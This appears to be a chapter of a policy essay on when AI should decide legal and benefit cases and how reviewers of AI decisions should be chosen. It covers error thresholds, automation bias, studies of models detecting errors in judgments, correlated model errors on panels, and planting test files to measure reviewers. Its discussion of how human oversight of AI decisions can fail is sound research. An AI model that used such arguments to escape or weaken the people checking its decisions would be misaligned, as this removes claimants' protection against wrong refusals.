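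Two parts of the court's reasoning in *Mathews* don't suit decisions made by AI. The court judged the risk of error across ordinary cases rather than rare exceptions. Daniel's agency gets 95% of all decisions right, so a court might accept its procedure, even though it wrongly refuses every entitled person with his kind of illness. A court would notice these errors only if it treated those claimants as a separate group. The court in *Mathews* also assumed that a later hearing could repair most of the harm. If only 5% of wrongly refused people appeal, later hearings repair almost none of it.

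The test can also favour a cheaper remedy than human review, such as a letter that states the reason for refusal. In 2017 a federal court in Texas let Houston teachers pursue a due process claim because they could not check the secret software that scored their work. A human signature on the scores would still have left them unable to check the software.

Legislators can require a human decision even where the Constitution doesn't. Since 2025, California has let health insurers deny care as medically unnecessary only if a doctor or other licensed professional makes the decision. Insurers there can still use AI to approve treatment, so the requirement covers only the decisions that patients need protection from.

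### Courts that reserve judging for judges

Some courts have set stricter limits for their own judges. Quebec's courts adopted joint guidelines in 2026, after the newspaper *La Presse* reported that a judge's decision cited invented cases. Judges may use generative AI to polish or translate text they have written, do administrative work, and find information in specified sources. According to the lawyer Lee (2026), in *What Happens If a Judge Used AI to Write the Decision*, they may not use it to analyse facts, assess credibility, reason about the law, decide the outcome or draft the reasons. The guidelines would therefore rule out GaIA, the Brazilian tool that drafts decisions in a judge's own style.

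A judge who uses AI remains responsible for every quotation and citation, but doesn't have to disclose using it. Lee points out that a false citation may be a litigant's only clue that the judge used AI.

A South African judge reached a similar position on constitutional grounds. *FJL v TGO* concerned whether two children should move from a private school to a cheaper public one. An acting judge sided with the mother, who wanted them to stay, and the father sought permission to challenge the ruling. Three judges of the Johannesburg High Court heard an urgent appeal about where the children should go to school in the meantime, and all three agreed that they should stay at the private school.

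In a separate judgment, Justice Ingrid Opperman discussed 11 discrepancies in the acting judge's original ruling, including wrong citations, misquotations and a case that does not exist. Opperman thought AI was the most plausible explanation, at least for the invented case, but made no finding that the acting judge had used it. Section 34 of South Africa's constitution guarantees a fair public hearing before a court or another independent tribunal. Opperman wrote that the litigants would not have had such a hearing if "the true decision-maker was a machine". Other judges may treat these remarks as persuasive but not binding, because the appeal did not depend on this point. Polity's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Judicial decision-making* (2026) called the case one of the country's first on the subject.

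Courts already had a similar rule for human helpers. In *The Honourable Mr Justice Claude*, the lawyer Milo (2026) recalls drafting an arbitration award as a trainee in 1999, under the arbitrator's direction. The losing company later found out and challenged the award. South Africa's Supreme Court of Appeal upheld it because the parties had agreed to the assistance, and said the question was whether the arbitrator "exercised his own judgment in deciding the issues". That test permits AI drafting in principle, while Quebec's guidelines forbid it outright. Quebec's ban is easier for a judge to follow, because someone who edits a persuasive draft may honestly believe that they reached its conclusion themselves.

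Milo adds that parties to an arbitration can agree to give AI a larger role, because the arbitrator's power comes from their consent. Benefit claimants and criminal defendants have no comparable choice.

### Four arguments for a human last word

Many supporters of human judges cite accountability. The Quebec guidelines describe generative AI as "not subject to any form of accountability", while Opperman could send the judgment in *FJL v TGO* to the Legal Practice Council to consider professional misconduct. But legal systems rarely punish judges for honest mistakes, and mostly hold them to account by requiring reasons and allowing appeals. An agency can likewise give reasons for its software's decisions, accept reversals and pay compensation. Accountability is therefore a reason to require a person or institution to answer for each decision, but not to require that a person make it. A token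 human can even weaken accountability. An official who has two minutes to approve each file may take the blame for a fault nobody could have spotted in that time. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

Mercy is harder to replace. In Scottish Legal News' *Lord Sumption warns AI should never replace human judges*, the retired UK Supreme Court justice argues that judges need to empathise with people's failings and that moral and emotional responses are part of judging. His argument is convincing where the law leaves a choice, as with Ruth's late application, and Katz and Zamir found that models handle such choices more rigidly than people do. But if the law requires a particular decision, mercy towards one side may be a mistake that harms the other. People also show mercy unevenly and can leave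 it unrecorded, as in the war-crimes experiment. An agency can keep the benefit of mercy by letting a person make exceptions, as long as that person records why and somebody compares the exceptions.

A third argument is that people have a right to be heard by someone who can understand them. Being heard can make the decision more accurate, as when Ruth could explain to the tribunal that her doctor had examined her before the second injury, though an AI system could ask about that too, and a rushed official might not. A person who has known pain or fear can also grasp what Ruth is saying in a way that software may not, even if the software scores better on tests. This is a stronger reason to give her a hearing with a person than to have a person sign the decision, since an official who never speaks to Ruth offers her little understanding either.

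The strongest argument for human control is about how the law develops. When a tribunal decides for the first time whether "unable to work" covers someone with good days, its choice affects thousands of people. A legislature can give judges the authority to make such choices and can overrule them afterwards. A software update has no such authority, yet one changed how much proof customers needed in the Lemon disputes. Lim and Akdemir found that common-law judges tend to see AI as a threat to their control over precedent, while Chinese judges welcome it as a way to standardise decisions. Even if the common-law judges are right, judges need to decide only the new legal questions, including those in cases too small for anyone to appeal.

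### When a human override adds errors

If AI makes fewer mistakes than people, letting people overrule it seems likely to make decisions worse. But what matters is whether the person corrects more decisions than they spoil, and a less accurate person can do that by noticing things the AI misses. As before, e is the AI's error rate, and d and f are a reviewer's chances of correcting a wrong decision and spoiling a right one. If a person checks every decision in a group, the number of mistakes falls only if

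e > f ÷ (d + f)

With d at 60% and f at 5%, the threshold is 7.7%. At Daniel's agency, all 5,000 mistakes are among the 40,000 refusals, so 12.5% of refusals are wrong but none of the 60,000 grants are.

| What a person checks | Mistakes corrected | Mistakes added | Wrong decisions left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 5,000 |
| All refusals | 3,000 | 1,750 | 3,750 |
| All decisions | 3,000 | 4,750 | 6,750 |

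Checking only refusals reduces mistakes by a quarter, while checking everything increases them by more than a third. California's rule for health insurers therefore makes sense, at least if insurers' AI errs mostly towards denial. The threshold also depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. If the agency considers a wrong refusal three times as harmful as a wrong grant, checking refusals is worthwhile if more than about 2.7% of them are wrong. These figures assume that the reviewer really examines the file, but people often accept a machine's output when they shouldn't.

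The law professor Aziz Huq makes a broader case against a general right to a human decision in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020). Huq examines several possible grounds for the right, including accuracy, the chance to take part, individual treatment and effects on the rest of society, and concludes that none of them justifies it in every case. People also use generalisations and hide their reasons, so replacing a machine with a person does not guarantee an individual or reasoned decision. Huq instead proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" that people could enforce in court.

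A system is well calibrated if its estimates match what happens, so that about 10% of the people it scores as 10% likely to be entitled to a benefit turn out to be entitled. This standard is useful, but it could fail to protect Daniel. Suppose 10,000 claimants receive that score and 1,000 of them are entitled. The score is calibrated even if all 1,000 have an illness that comes and goes, like Daniel's, and the other 9,000 do not. The standard would protect him only if the agency also checked calibration among people with his kind of illness. He could not prove the fault from his own file, so enforcing the right would require audits and lawyers who can act for a group. Huq's argument also works better for forecasts, such as those used in bail decisions, than for questions of discretion, where no later event shows whether a score was right.

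Others would let AI decide and involve a person only on appeal. Sir Geoffrey Vos, as head of civil justice in England and Wales, suggested in 2023 that AI might at some stage take some decisions, starting with very minor ones. He wanted the parties to know which decisions a machine had made and always to be able to appeal to a human judge. This arrangement could suit a dispute over a small debt, where both sides can see the evidence and either can appeal. It would do little for Daniel if only one in 20 wrong decisions reached an appeal, as in the earlier calculation.

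### What people consider fair

Sumption predicts that people will be less willing to accept losing a case when a machine decides it than when a human does. Experiments partly support this, although in most of them the participants imagined a case rather than reacting to one they had lost.

Benjamin Minhao Chen, Alexander Stremitzer and Kevin Tobia tested the idea in *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (2022). In two experiments, members of the public read about legal proceedings and rated their fairness. The descriptions varied in whether the judge was a human or an AI, whether the litigant had a hearing, and whether people could understand how the judge reached decisions. Participants considered human judges fairer. But a hearing and understandable decisions raised the AI's rating and could close some or perhaps all of the gap, especially when the human judge offered neither.

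People seemed to prefer humans more because they believed humans would be accurate and thorough than because they felt that a machine insults a person's dignity. If so, the gap in ratings could shrink as people see evidence that AI decides well. The experiments predate today's language models, so the gap may already have grown or shrunk.

*Perceptions of Justice by Algorithms*, by Gizem Yalcin and colleagues (2023), reported two experiments with 1,822 participants and a combined analysis covering 3,039. People recognised that an algorithmic judge would be cheaper and faster, but they trusted human judges more and were more willing to go to court before one. They trusted the algorithm less in emotionally complex cases than in technically complex or simple ones. This supports treating emotionally complex cases, such as custody disputes, differently from simple ones, such as unpaid invoices.

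In *What's the Appeal?* (2022), Henrietta Lyons and colleagues measured what people value in a review of an algorithm's decision. They had people choose repeatedly between processes that differed in who reviewed the decision, how the review worked and how long it took. People preferred a human reviewer, a chance to take part and a quick answer. In a separate survey, respondents rated human review with participation as the fairest process. Some of their reasons concerned dignity and being properly understood, but they also thought this process gave them the best chance of winning. People may therefore prefer human review partly because they want a second chance with someone more lenient.

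People's opinion of AI in court also depends on the stage at which it is used. Dovilė Barysė and Roee Sarel's *Algorithms in the court* (2024) surveyed people about using AI to collect information, analyse it, choose a decision and carry it out. Respondents generally considered AI fairest for collecting information. The survey was exploratory, so it is better evidence of which uses people would object to than of how strongly they would object.

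Perceived fairness is a poor measure of whether decisions are right. In an experiment by Ruotong Wang and colleagues (2020), people rated an algorithm as fairer when it decided in their favour, and this affected their ratings more than being told the algorithm was heavily biased against some groups. An agency that relied on satisfaction surveys could end up with a system that is polite but often wrong. A court still has reason to care about perceived fairness, because people who see a process as unfair may be less willing to obey the result. It should ask people who lost whether the process was fair, and check separately whether the decisions were right.

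### A rule for each type of case

An agency or court should first check whether the law requires a human to make the final decision. If it doesn't, the choice depends on what the case involves and how much harm a mistake would do.

| Type of case | Role for AI | When a person decides |
|---|---|---|
| Jail, asylum, or taking a child from its parents | Advice at most | Always, before the decision takes effect |
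| A new question of law | Research and finding affected cases | Before AI applies an answer to anyone |
| A request for mercy or an exception | Collecting the facts | Always, unless the exception has become a fixed rule |
| Conflicting testimony or medical evidence | A summary for the decision-maker | Always, until tests show that AI does better |
| Refusing or stopping a benefit someone lives on | Granting clear claims and flagging doubtful ones | Before any refusal, if refusals are above the error threshold |
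| A routine application with little at stake | The whole decision | On request, and in a random audit |
| A small claim where both sides agreed to AI | The whole decision | On appeal by either side |

The accuracy argument is most uncomfortable in the first row, because if AI proved better than judges at recognising innocent defendants, excluding it would send innocent people to jail. A court could use AI to check the judge's decision without giving it the last word. If the judge would jail a defendant and the AI's assessment differs, a second judge could decide the case before the sentence starts. The court would have to test whether these second decisions correct more mistakes than they add.

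For benefits, the agency should calculate the threshold separately for each kind of case. In the invented tribunal's test, the AI erred in 2% of routine files and 28% of files with conflicting medical evidence. Checks by the reviewers described above would make the routine decisions slightly worse and the others much better. An agency that does not yet know its error rates should have a person decide every refusal that could leave someone without money for food or rent. It should use those decisions to measure how often the AI would have been wrong.

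## Choosing who hears the appeal

A good reviewer has a high chance of correcting a wrong decision (d in the earlier formula) and a low chance of overturning a right one (f). A reviewer who reversed everything would correct every mistake but also overturn every right decision. An agency therefore has to compare both numbers for each reviewer it could use, whether a person, another AI system or a mix. Baseball could let a machine review umpires because the machine measures pitches almost perfectly, but nothing can measure Ruth's ability to work in the same way. Even where claimants have a right to a human reviewer, the agency must still decide whether to show that person an AI's advice.

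### Automation bias and its opposite

Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's output when they should reject it. Suppose an AI tool prepares Daniel's file for the reviewer hearing his appeal. If the tool doesn't flag a letter from his employer and the reviewer overlooks it, the reviewer makes an error of omission. If the tool labels Daniel fit for work and the reviewer agrees, despite a medical report in the file that contradicts this, the reviewer makes an error of commission.

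People also reject good advice, which is often called algorithm aversion. They make both mistakes because it is hard to judge when a machine is right. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Ben Green, 2021) cites experiments in which people relied on inaccurate predictions and discounted accurate ones. Advice could improve their accuracy, but they typically departed from it at the wrong times.

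Training reduces automation bias but does not remove it, and explaining a wrong recommendation can make people trust it more. Asking people for a preliminary decision before they see the machine's suggestion has worked better. A reviewer could record a provisional view of Daniel's claim before reading the AI's reasons, but would still know what the AI decided, because Daniel would only appeal a refusal.

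### Bail hearings in Dane County

A randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, tested what happens when judges see the Public Safety Assessment, a bail tool that scores defendants on their age and criminal history. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) reports that court staff numbered cases as they arrived, which made it essentially random whether the judge saw the tool's recommendation. The court commissioners who act as judges at these hearings did not have to follow the recommendation, according to the Dane County Community Justice Council's *2024 Year in Review*.

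Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues analysed 1,891 cases in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024). In each case, the judge either required cash bail or released the defendant without a deposit. The percentages below are calculated from the paper's counts.

| | Judge did not see the recommendation | Judge saw the recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Tool recommended cash bail | 36.5% | 35.3% |
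| Judge required cash bail | 25.2% | 25.6% |
| Judge and tool agreed | 69.9% | 75.5% |

Judges agreed with the tool 75.5% of the time when they saw its output and almost 70% of the time when they didn't, so the higher figure alone is weak evidence that they approved its output without thinking. An agency that wants to know whether its reviewers defer to AI needs the same comparison, because a high agreement rate may only mean that most cases are easy.

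The recommendations did not significantly change how often judges were wrong about who would miss court or be arrested again. They also did not make judges noticeably better at choosing which ones to reject. The tool's needless harshness was greatest for non-white defendants. Replacing the judge with a large language model also gave worse results. Judges protected defendants from a harsh tool mainly by deciding much as they would have without it. These are interim data, which Ben-Michael and colleagues use to illustrate their method, not as the trial's final results.

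### Judges who override well and badly

An average can hide large differences between judges. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied 62 judges who could override an algorithm's bail recommendations, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that some of them outperformed the algorithm. Those judges were less likely to release defendants who faced violent charges with aggravating circumstances. The judges who did worse than the algorithm were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which is a weak predictor of misconduct before trial.

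Both groups used information beyond the algorithm's recommendation, but only the first group chose information that mattered. An agency should therefore record the reason for each override, evaluate each reviewer separately, and check who benefits from the overrides. In Virginia, Stevenson and Doleac found that judges' departures from a sentencing tool's advice were linked to longer sentences for Black defendants.

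### Green's case against human oversight rules

Green examined 41 policy documents that call for people to oversee government algorithms. Some restrict fully automated decisions, some stress that officials keep their discretion, and others require "meaningful" human involvement. Green argues that all of them rely on people to catch an algorithm's mistakes, and most evidence suggests people can't do this reliably. Agencies usually adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, and then ask those staff to check it.

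The rules can also do harm by making a poor system look safe and shifting blame to its operators. Detroit police arrested the wrong man after a false facial recognition match. The police chief blamed sloppy investigative work, although he admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green would require agencies to show that people can oversee a system, and then to seek approval from the public or an elected body, before using it.

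Dyevre and Shahvaroughi reply that field studies of judges do not suggest over-reliance, and that in Virginia the tool's influence shrank over time. This answers only part of Green's argument, because a judge who ignores an algorithm is not necessarily correcting its mistakes. A stronger reply is that an appeal gives the reviewer help that people in most of these studies lacked. For example, Ruth could point out that her doctor had examined her before the second injury. But Daniel can't give such help if nobody has told him why he lost, so this reply holds only if the notice clearly explains the decision. Even if appeals work better than Green expects, an agency can still test its reviewers before relying on them.

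### JudgeGPT in Pakistan's trial courts

AI can also help judges with research and writing without recommending an outcome. Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash built such an assistant for Pakistan's trial courts and describe it in *Courts of Tomorrow* (2026). The assistant is called JudgeGPT, the same name as Ferrari and colleagues' article. It uses a GPT-4 model and searches about 128,000 Pakistani court opinions and 943 statutes.

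Researchers randomly divided 1,559 judges into three groups. The first group of 1,197 received an AI assistant and training in how to use it. A second group of 180 received the assistant and a general course on technology and law, and the remaining 182 took only the general course. The judges trained to use the assistant sent it about 212 prompts each, compared with 25 for those who had it without that training. The training also led them to use it more for improving and summarising text and less for open-ended legal questions, whose answers are harder to check.

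Districts with more of these trained judges resolved more cases. A district with the median share resolved about 1,848 more a year, an increase of 6.3%. The number of appeals per 1,000 resolved cases hardly changed, and if anything fell slightly. But a steady appeal rate is weak evidence of accuracy, and reversal rates won't be available for years.

The researchers also had a language model compare opinions that each judge wrote before and after the trial began. It rated the later opinion better in about 59% of comparisons for judges trained on the tool, and 42% for judges without it. The combined choices of two Pakistani lawyers matched the model's about 71% of the time, so the measure captures something that lawyers also value. But a well-written opinion can still reach the wrong result. The trial supports giving reviewers AI and proper training to save time, but it does not show that they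 would correct more mistakes.

### AI reviewers that look for errors

An AI reviewer needs to recognise a mistake in somebody else's decision, which is a different task from deciding a case. In *AR-BENCH*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this with 8,700 Chinese criminal judgments, some of which they had altered. In one, they changed a conviction for contract fraud to ordinary fraud and replaced the reasons and sentence to match. Other altered judgments left out a charge, ignored a mitigating circumstance, or set a prison term or fine outside the legal range. The researchers asked 14 models whether each judgment contained an error, what kind it was and how to correct it.

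The published scores imply that about a fifth of the judgments contained an error. They also let us estimate how many errors each model found and how many sound judgments it wrongly flagged. The last column applies the earlier threshold, f ÷ (d + f), which is the error rate above which checking every decision reduces mistakes. This assumes that the reviewer properly corrects every real error it finds.

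| Model | Accuracy | Errors found (d) | Sound judgments flagged (f) | Error rate needed for checks to help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 92% | About 71% | About 2.5% | 3% |
| Qwen3-Max | 92% | About 86% | About 6.5% | 7% |
| GPT-5.1 | 86% | About 84% | About 13% | 13% |
| GPT-4o | 81% | About 94% | About 22% | 19% |

Kimi-K2-Thinking and Qwen3-Max are almost equally accurate but suit different caseloads. If 5% of decisions are wrong, Kimi-K2-Thinking would reduce the number of mistakes and Qwen3-Max would increase it. GPT-4o found the most errors of the four but would do the most harm where errors are rare. LawLLM-7B, a model built for legal work, flagged nearly every judgment and scored only 26%.

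Models were worse at correcting errors than at finding them. Even when told what kind of error a judgment contained, Qwen3-Max corrected only 74% and GPT-5.1 only 51%. Omitted charges were particularly hard to correct. Wrong fines were harder to detect than wrong charges or prison terms, especially when the law sets the fine as a percentage of the money involved. On a sample of 150 judgments, human annotators scored 70 for correction and Qwen3-Max scored 54. An agency could therefore let AI flag doubtful decisions and leave a person to decide what to do about them. Newer models have probably narrowed the gap.

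Li and colleagues gave the models the facts as settled, so the test did not measure how well they handle conflicting evidence. Qwen3-Max detected errors more accurately when it saw the court's reasons, even flawed ones, than when it saw only the facts and the outcome. Adding the text of the laws did not help.

### When a panel of three is better than one reviewer

Many appeal courts use panels, and the Condorcet jury theorem explains when a panel is more accurate than one of its members. Suppose there are two possible outcomes, each of three reviewers is right with probability p, and they make their mistakes independently. The majority is right if all three are right or exactly two are, which has a probability of

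p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

If three reviewers are each right 80% of the time and their mistakes are independent, all three are right in 51.2% of cases and exactly two are right in 38.4%. A panel that decides by majority is therefore right 89.6% of the time, and makes about half as many mistakes as a single reviewer.

However, if each reviewer is wrong more often than right, the panel does worse than one person. In one of the eight versions of the choice-of-law test, only 18% of judges applied the expected law. A majority of three such judges would be right about 9% of the time, and a larger panel would do even worse.

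If three copies of one model share a fault, using all three is no better than using one, because all three would refuse Daniel. The table shows what happens when three different reviewers, each right 80% of the time, share some of their mistakes. In the middle row, all three are wrong on the same 10% of cases, and each makes its other mistakes independently.

| Share of each reviewer's mistakes that all three make | Majority is right | Unanimous decisions that are wrong |
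|---|---|---|
| None | 89.6% | 1.5% |
| Half | 86.9% | 14% |
| All | 80% | 20% |

If three models on a panel share half their mistakes, the panel's accuracy is less than three percentage points lower than if their mistakes were independent, but its unanimous decisions are about nine times as likely to be wrong. An agency that skipped human review whenever the three models agreed could miss most of the mistakes they share.

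### Different models with the same mistakes

Using models from different companies does not guarantee that their errors are independent. Kim and colleagues, in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If a question had three wrong answers and each model picked one at random, they would match a third of the time. Models from the same company or with the same design shared more mistakes, but larger and more accurate models shared many even when their companies and designs differed.

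An agency either grants or refuses a benefit claim, so two models that are both wrong about a claim always give the same answer. The important measure is how often the second model is wrong in the same cases as the first. Suppose an agency tests two candidate AI reviewers on the 400 closed files from the earlier example, 34 of which its first AI got wrong.

| | Reviewer X | Reviewer Y |
|---|---|---|
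| Accuracy on all 400 files | 91% | 90% |
| Corrects, out of the first AI's 34 mistakes | 6 | 24 |
| Spoils, out of its 366 right decisions | 8 | 30 |

X is slightly more accurate overall but would repeat 28 of the first AI's 34 mistakes. Y is the better choice for appeals if many of the appealed decisions are wrong, but it would introduce more errors than it corrected if it checked all 400 decisions.

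Hasday imagines a society of AI appeal judges that deliberate with each other before deciding. Deliberation could help if one model raises a correct point that the others missed and they accept it. But the models' mistakes would no longer be independent, and Suttle and Lillis found that a skilled AI advocate can sway an AI judge whichever side the advocate argues. Each model should therefore record its own answer before the discussion starts.

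### The Default Assistant in Los Angeles

The best evidence for combining people and AI comes from debt cases in Los Angeles. When a defendant does not respond to a lawsuit, the court can enter a default judgment for the plaintiff. Only 6% of defendants respond in the city's debt collection cases, so court staff check the paperwork themselves, spending about four minutes on each case. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) audited 188 cases that the court had granted. They found that 4% should have failed altogether, 10% should have ended in a smaller award, and 32% contained errors that the plaintiff should have fixed first.

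The Default Assistant checks each legal requirement, recommends an answer and links it to the exact lines in the case file that support it. In the experiment, 66 law students reviewed 12 cases each, with up to ten minutes per case, and a random half of the students had the assistant. Those with the assistant were 5.3 percentage points more accurate on the average requirement and about 26% faster than those without it. The assistant runs on GPT-4.1, the model that always applied the wrong state's law in Wyoming, so a poor result on one task does not rule a model out for another.

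| Requirement | Accuracy without AI | Accuracy with AI | Reduction in errors | Reduction in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence supports the amount owed when the lender wrote off the debt | 86% | 95% | 62% | 30% |
| Evidence supports the debtor's address | 85% | 92% | 48% | 31% |
| Evidence supports the last payment date, and the claim is in time | 78% | 88% | 47% | 34% |
| Evidence shows every sale of the debt | 88% | 93% | 44% (not significant) | 18% (not significant) |
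| The request matches the original complaint | 90% | 91% | 5% (not significant) | 24% |

The assistant helped most where students had to search many pages for a fact they could verify at a glance. It helped less clearly with tracing who had owned the debt, which takes more reasoning. When checking whether the request matched the complaint, students with the assistant were slightly less accurate than the assistant alone (91% against 93%). They caught most of the assistant's mistakes but accepted some wrong recommendations on points that unaided students got right.

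Even with the assistant, most rejections could be wrong when few cases have a fatal defect. Unaided students rejected 73% of cases with a fatal defect and wrongly rejected 18% of the others. With the assistant, these figures were 82% and 9%. If 40 of 1,000 cases had a fatal defect, students with the assistant would reject 33 of those 40 and 86 of the other 960, so a judge should look again at each rejection. These estimates are rough because only 11 of the reviews involved a fatal defect. Experienced staff might also use the assistant differently and have less time.

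### Combining a person and an AI reviewer

An agency can also have a person and an AI review each appeal separately and then combine their answers. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 appeals are against wrong decisions, and that the two reviewers make their mistakes independently. Suppose also that the person corrects 60% of wrong decisions and wrongly overturns 5% of right ones, while the AI corrects 80% and wrongly overturns 10%.

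| Rule | Wrong decisions corrected | Right decisions spoiled | Wrong decisions left |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person decides | 180 | 35 | 155 |
| The AI decides | 240 | 70 | 130 |
| Reverse if either wants to | 276 | About 102 | About 126 |
| Reverse only if both want to | 144 | About 4 | About 160 |
| A second person decides when they disagree | About 223 | About 8 | About 85 |

The last rule leaves the fewest mistakes, and the second person decides only 230 of the 1,000 appeals. That person should be as accurate as the first and should not know which answer came from the AI.

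For Daniel, however, this rule could be worse than having one person decide. If the AI reviewer shares the first system's fault, it will always vote against him. He then has to convince both people, and his chance of success falls from 60% to 0.6 × 0.6, or 36%. The agency should leave the AI out of any group of cases where it is known to repeat the first system's mistakes. Where nobody yet knows whether it does, the first person's vote to reverse should be enough to overturn a refusal that could leave someone without money for rent.

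### A reviewer for each type of error

| Possible error | Who should review it | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| A wrong date, sum or missing document | A person with an AI that links to the evidence | Items the AI failed to flag |
| A clear rule wrongly applied to agreed facts | A person and a different AI, separately | Mistakes both AI systems make |
| A rule that most adjudicators may misread | A person with authority to settle its meaning | A panel trained on the same faulty guidance |
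| Conflicting medical evidence or testimony | A person who hears the claimant | An AI summary that leaves out one side |
| A discretionary choice, such as excusing a late application | A person, or a panel if the stakes are high | Large differences between reviewers |
| A fault already found in the first AI | A person, without advice from that AI | Similar cases that nobody appealed |

The agency may not know which type of error an appeal involves until somebody reads it. A person can sort the appeals with a short first reading, as long as staff can reassign a case later. Ruth's appeal involved both medical evidence and a late application, so a person should hear all of it. An AI could still check whether she applied on day 104.

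### Planting known errors in the reviewer's caseload

An agency can measure d and f directly by adding test files with known answers to the reviewer's normal work. These files can be modeled on the altered judgments in AR-BENCH. The agency starts with closed claims that several people have re-decided without seeing the original result. It takes 100 claims that deserved a grant and, for each, writes a refusal that rests on one known error, such as counting the 90 days from the wrong date. It adds 100 claims that deserved a refusal, each with a sound refusal decision. Each file also needs a realistic appeal letter, and the letters in the two groups should be equally well written.

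Staff change the names in the test files and add a few files a week. Reviewers should know that the agency runs such tests, but not which files are tests, and staff must remove the test files before any decision letter goes out. The share of wrong decisions in the test files should stay close to that in real appeals, because too many errors may make reviewers unusually suspicious.

If a reviewer reverses 60 of the 100 wrong refusals and 5 of the 100 right ones, d is 60% and f is 5%. The margin of error for d is about ten percentage points. If only 20 of the files contain one type of error, the margin for that type is about 21 points, so the test can detect only large differences between types.

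The same files can measure automation bias. The agency gives each file to several reviewers and decides at random whether they see no AI advice, right advice or wrong advice. Suppose the results for the wrong refusals are as follows:

| Advice shown with a wrong refusal | Reviewers who reverse it |
|---|---|
| None | 60% |
| "Reverse", which is right | 75% |
| "Uphold", which is wrong | 40% |

Wrong advice costs 20 percentage points, which is the effect of automation bias. A quarter of reviewers also reject or overlook the right advice. Let q be the share of wrong refusals on which the AI gives the right advice. Showing the advice helps wrongly refused claimants only if

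75% × q + 40% × (1 − q) > 60%

which means that q must be above about 57%. An AI could be right about 95% of all appeals and still fail this test, if most of its mistakes concern people whom the agency wrongly refused. For claimants like Daniel, q would be zero if the adviser shared the first AI's fault, and hiding its advice would raise their chance of winning from 40% to 60%. The agency should make the same comparison for the right refusals, because advice that helps reviewers correct mistakes may also lead them to spoil sound decisions.

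Planted errors are probably easier to find than real ones, and the agency can plant only the kinds of error it has thought of. It should therefore also test reviewers on real wrong decisions found in its random audits. It should run the test before appointing an AI reviewer and after every update, and show human reviewers which errors they missed.

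## Setting what the reviewer may re-examine and what record must be kept

Even a good reviewer can leave a wrong decision in place if the rules forbid re-examining the disputed point, or if nobody kept the material that would expose the mistake. An appeal system therefore needs a standard of review, which sets how wrong a decision must look before a reviewer may change it, and a record of how the first adjudicator reached the decision.

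### Three standards of review

American courts choose the standard of review according to the kind of question, and many other legal systems do something similar. Ruth's case contained all three kinds of question.

| Question | Standard | When the reviewer may reverse | Example from Ruth's case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | Fresh review ("de novo") | Whenever the reviewer reads the rule differently | The official took "unable to work" to mean unable to do any job, and the reviewer thinks it means her old job |
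| Fact | Clear error | Only when firmly convinced that the finding is wrong | Two doctors disagree about how long she can sit. The official believed one, so the finding stands even if the reviewer would have believed the other |
| Discretion | Abuse of discretion | Only if the choice is unreasonable or rests on an improper ground | The official refused to excuse the two weeks' delay without considering that she was in hospital |

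Ruth's tribunal decided everything afresh and accepted new evidence, as benefit tribunals often do. A court looking for clear error would normally have read only the official's file. The doctor's remark about seated work supported the refusal, so Ruth would probably have lost there.

### Whether the reasons for deference apply to AI

Lawyers usually defend deference on facts on the ground that the trial judge watched the witnesses and the appeal judges did not. This reason fails for AI. When an AI system decides from a file, the reviewer can read the same file, and if the system interviews claimants, it can record the interviews in full. The reason also can't fully justify deference to human judges, because the US federal rules require appeal courts to defer on facts even when the trial judge decided from documents alone.

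Experience is another reason to defer to the first decision, because a judge who has heard thousands of disability claims may notice something that a generalist appeal judge would miss. A language model has been trained on more legal text than any judge has read, but it doesn't learn from a reversal unless somebody retrains it or changes its instructions. Test results are a better reason to trust it, but they cover only the version and the types of case that the agency tested.

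Experience matters most for discretionary choices. Reviewers also defer on these choices because of who was given the power to make them. A legislature that lets officials excuse late applications wants them to use their judgement. If an official leaves the choice to software, the reviewer may have no official's judgement to respect. If the agency wrote its policy on late applications into the software's instructions, the reviewer can at least examine that policy.

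Judges also earn deference by giving reasons. A reviewer who can see that the judge considered the evidence and applied the right rule has some grounds to let the decision stand. But this holds only if the reasons are connected to how the adjudicator reached the decision, which is doubtful for AI.

Cost and finality are good reasons for deference whoever decided first. People need to know when a dispute is over, and fresh review takes longer. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, expresses the limit as

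V × L ≤ C

where V is the number of items to review, L is the time each one needs and C is the time that reviewers have. Suppose a tribunal has 6,000 reviewer hours a year, and an appeal takes four hours to decide afresh but an hour and a half with deference. It can decide 1,500 appeals afresh or 4,000 with deference. If AI-written appeals push the number to 3,000, fresh review of everything would need 12,000 hours, and the reviewers would have to skim. Naito cites research on patent examiners which found that those with fewer hours per application searched less, granted more patents and granted weaker ones.

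Hiring more reviewers may not prevent overload for long. Naito calculates that if the workload grows by 30% a year, doubling the reviewers' capacity once postpones overload by only 2.6 years. The model is theoretical and its growth rates are assumptions. Still, a tribunal with limited hours should reserve fresh review for the questions that need it most. An agency that saves money by letting AI make first decisions can also spend some of the savings on reviewers.

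### When a more accurate system deserves deference

If tests show that an AI system is more accurate than the people who review its decisions, then when a reviewer disagrees with it about the same file, the reviewer is more likely to be wrong, at least on average. Deferring to the system would then protect claimants and the agency from reviewers' mistakes.

The earlier formula can test this argument. Deference lowers both the chance of correcting a wrong decision (d) and the chance of overturning a right one (f). Suppose d is 80% and f is 10% under fresh review, and d falls to 40% and f to 1% when reviewers defer.

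| Wrong decisions among 1,000 appeals | Wrong after fresh review | Wrong after deferential review |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 105 | About 40 |
| 200 | 120 | 128 |
| 500 | 150 | 305 |

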